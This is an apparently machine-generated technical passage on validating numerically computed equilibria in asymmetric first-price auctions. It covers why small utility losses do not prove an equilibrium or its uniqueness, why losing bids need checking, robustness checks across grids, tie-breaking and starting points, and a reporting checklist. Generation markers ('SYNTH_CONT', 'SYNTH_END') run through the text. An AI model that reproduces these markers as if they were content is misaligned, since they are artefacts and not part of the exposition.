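Payoffs are flat near the best bid, so a noticeable error in the bid reduces the payoff only slightly. If the rival bids half their value, a bid that is off by d reduces the payoff by 2d². A bid that loses at most 0.00001 can therefore be off by about 0.002, and one that loses at most 0.01 can be off by about 0.07. Bosshard and colleagues found differences of up to 0.0039 between their computed bid functions and the known equilibria, although they had set the program to accept losses of at most 0.00001.

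A search may return an approximate equilibrium when no exact one exists. In Maskin and Riley's example of an auction with no equilibrium, bidder 2's value is 1, bidder 1's is 1 or 2, and a coin toss breaks ties. Suppose everyone bids 1, except that bidder 1 bids 1.001 when their value is 2. Bidder 1 could then save almost 0.001 by bidding closer to 1, and nobody else can gain anything. We can make this possible saving as small as we like by replacing 1.001 with a bid closer to 1.

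A small loss also doesn't show that the equilibrium is unique. In Kohring's runs on Kaplan and Zamir's auction, the estimated losses compared with a best response were 1.0% for the strong bidder and 2.3% for the weak one. That auction has a continuum of exact equilibria, and each of them has a loss of zero.

### Why losing bids need checking

In Kaplan and Zamir's auction, bidder 1's value lies between 0 and 5, and bidder 2's lies between 6 and 7. In the second equilibrium, bidder 2 never bids less than 4, and when bidder 1's value is below 4, bidder 1 bids more than that value and loses. Suppose we replace these losing bids with bids equal to bidder 1's value and leave all the other bids unchanged.

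Bidder 1 loses nothing from this change, because they still cannot win at a profit when their value is below 4. But when bidder 2's value is 6, they can now earn 1.8 by bidding 3, compared with 1.6 by bidding the prescribed 4. The new bid functions are therefore not an equilibrium, even though all the winning bids come from an equilibrium.

If bidder 2's value is v, the prescribed bid earns (v − 2)²/10, while a lower bid of v/2 earns v²/20, which is more when v is below about 6.83. Bidder 2's average loss is 0.088, or about 4% of what a best response would earn. In Kohring's test on an auction with a unique equilibrium, the weak bidder's estimated loss was about 5%. A threshold loose enough to accept that result would also accept these bid functions.

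A check limited to bids between 4 and 4.5, the range of winning bids a solver would return, would show no loss. The alternative bids tested have to include some below the lowest winning bid.

We can also work out how high bidder 1's losing bids need to be. A bid of 4 earns bidder 2 at least 1.6, so a lower bid b must win with probability at most 1.6/(6 − b). If bidder 1's bids rise with their value v, they must therefore bid at least

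6 − 8/v

when v is below 4 (or zero, if this is negative). The limit is 2 at a value of 2 and 3.33 at a value of 3. Bidder 1 therefore only has to overbid at values between 2 and 4, and truthful bids are high enough below that. Plotting the losing bids against this limit shows whether bidder 2 would want to deviate.

### Looking for other equilibria

If the candidate passes these tests, the next step is to repeat the search from different starting points. Bosshard and colleagues start from truthful bids and note that other starting points could lead to other equilibria. Their 50 runs of each auction differed only in the random numbers, so their close agreement shows that the program is reliable but doesn't show that the equilibrium is unique.

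The starting points should include different losing bids. Bosshard's program changes a bid only if it finds a better one nearby, so a bid that keeps losing can stay where it started. Kaplan and Zamir's construction, which spreads losing bids just below a chosen level m, provides starting points with overbidding. If searches started from several different levels each stay near their own level, the auction probably has a continuum of equilibria.

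The next check is to make the grids of bids and values finer. Some extra equilibria, such as both bidders bidding 1 in the earlier auction with values of 0 and 2.25, exist only on a coarse grid. Kaplan and Zamir's extra equilibria also exist with unrestricted bids, so a finer grid does not remove them. A finer grid of values may require more samples. Bosshard and colleagues found that adding values could make their results less accurate when the payoff estimates were noisy, because one bad estimate was enough to produce a large loss.

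The next check is to change the tie-breaking rule, because a candidate may be an equilibrium under only one rule, as when both bidders bid 1 in the earlier auction with known values of 1 and 2. Ties rarely matter with continuous values, but converting bid functions to steps can create them. Suppose two bidders with uniform values on [0,1] each bid half their value, rounded down to one of ten steps. A bidder with a value of 0.65 bids 0.3, ties 10% of the time, and could raise their expected profit by almost 0.0175 by bidding slightly more. Using 1,000 steps makes such gains about 100 times smaller.

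The next check is to run the search with the no-overbidding rule and again without it, using the overbidding starting points. If the winning bids change, the prediction depends on the rule. This check is unnecessary if all the lower endpoints are equal or the minimum bid is above them, because Kaplan and Zamir's extra equilibria cannot arise in those cases.

A final check is to run the same program on an auction with a known solution, preferably one with similar features. The auction with values on [0, 1/2] and [0, 1] is a good test of the top bid, which should be 1/3, but not of how the program handles different lower endpoints. If the answers disagree, the known solution may be wrong. Bosshard and colleagues got results that disagreed with a formula published by Ausubel and Baranov, who confirmed that the formula was wrong and supplied a correction.

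Agreement across many runs is evidence of uniqueness, but not proof. Suppose a second equilibrium attracts 5% of the starting points. Ten random starts would all miss it 60% of the time, and fifty would miss it 8% of the time. If the algorithm moves away from that equilibrium even when it starts nearby, more runs will not help find it.

Ahunbay and Bichler offer an alternative to repeated runs for auctions with a known equilibrium. They use a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably, to bound how far any coarse correlated equilibrium can be from the known one. If the bound shrinks to zero as the grid becomes finer, the average play of every no-regret algorithm must end up close to the known equilibrium, wherever the algorithm starts. However, the calculation was practical only for two bidders and grids of up to 21 values and bids, and it covers symmetric auctions.

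### What a mistake can cost

Someone who accepted the second equilibrium with truthful losing bids would predict revenue of 4.27, because losing bids do not affect the price. But bidder 2 would have a reason to bid less, and the only equilibrium outcome without overbidding has revenue of 3.99, so the prediction would be 7% too high.

An error can also affect the choice of minimum bid. Suppose the search returns the third equilibrium, with revenue of 5. A minimum bid of 5 would then seem pointless, because it leads to the same outcome. But if the bidders in fact never overbid, the minimum bid would raise revenue from 3.99 to 5.

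### What to report

Bosshard and colleagues argue that a utility loss is meaningful only alongside the settings used to calculate it. A report of a computed equilibrium should state:

- the value distributions, minimum bid and tie-breaking rule, and whether bidders could bid above their values
- the complete bid functions, including losing bids, in the exact form that was checked
- each bidder's average and largest loss, in money and as a share of their payoff, and whether these are estimates or upper bounds
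- the alternative bids, the number of values and samples, and the method used to find best responses
- the starting points, the number of runs, how many failed, and every distinct outcome, with its lowest winning bid, top bid and revenue
- what changed with a finer grid, another tie-breaking rule or no ban on overbidding, and how the program performed on a solved auction
- the theorem that guarantees uniqueness and how the auction meets its conditions or, if no theorem applies, that other equilibria may exist
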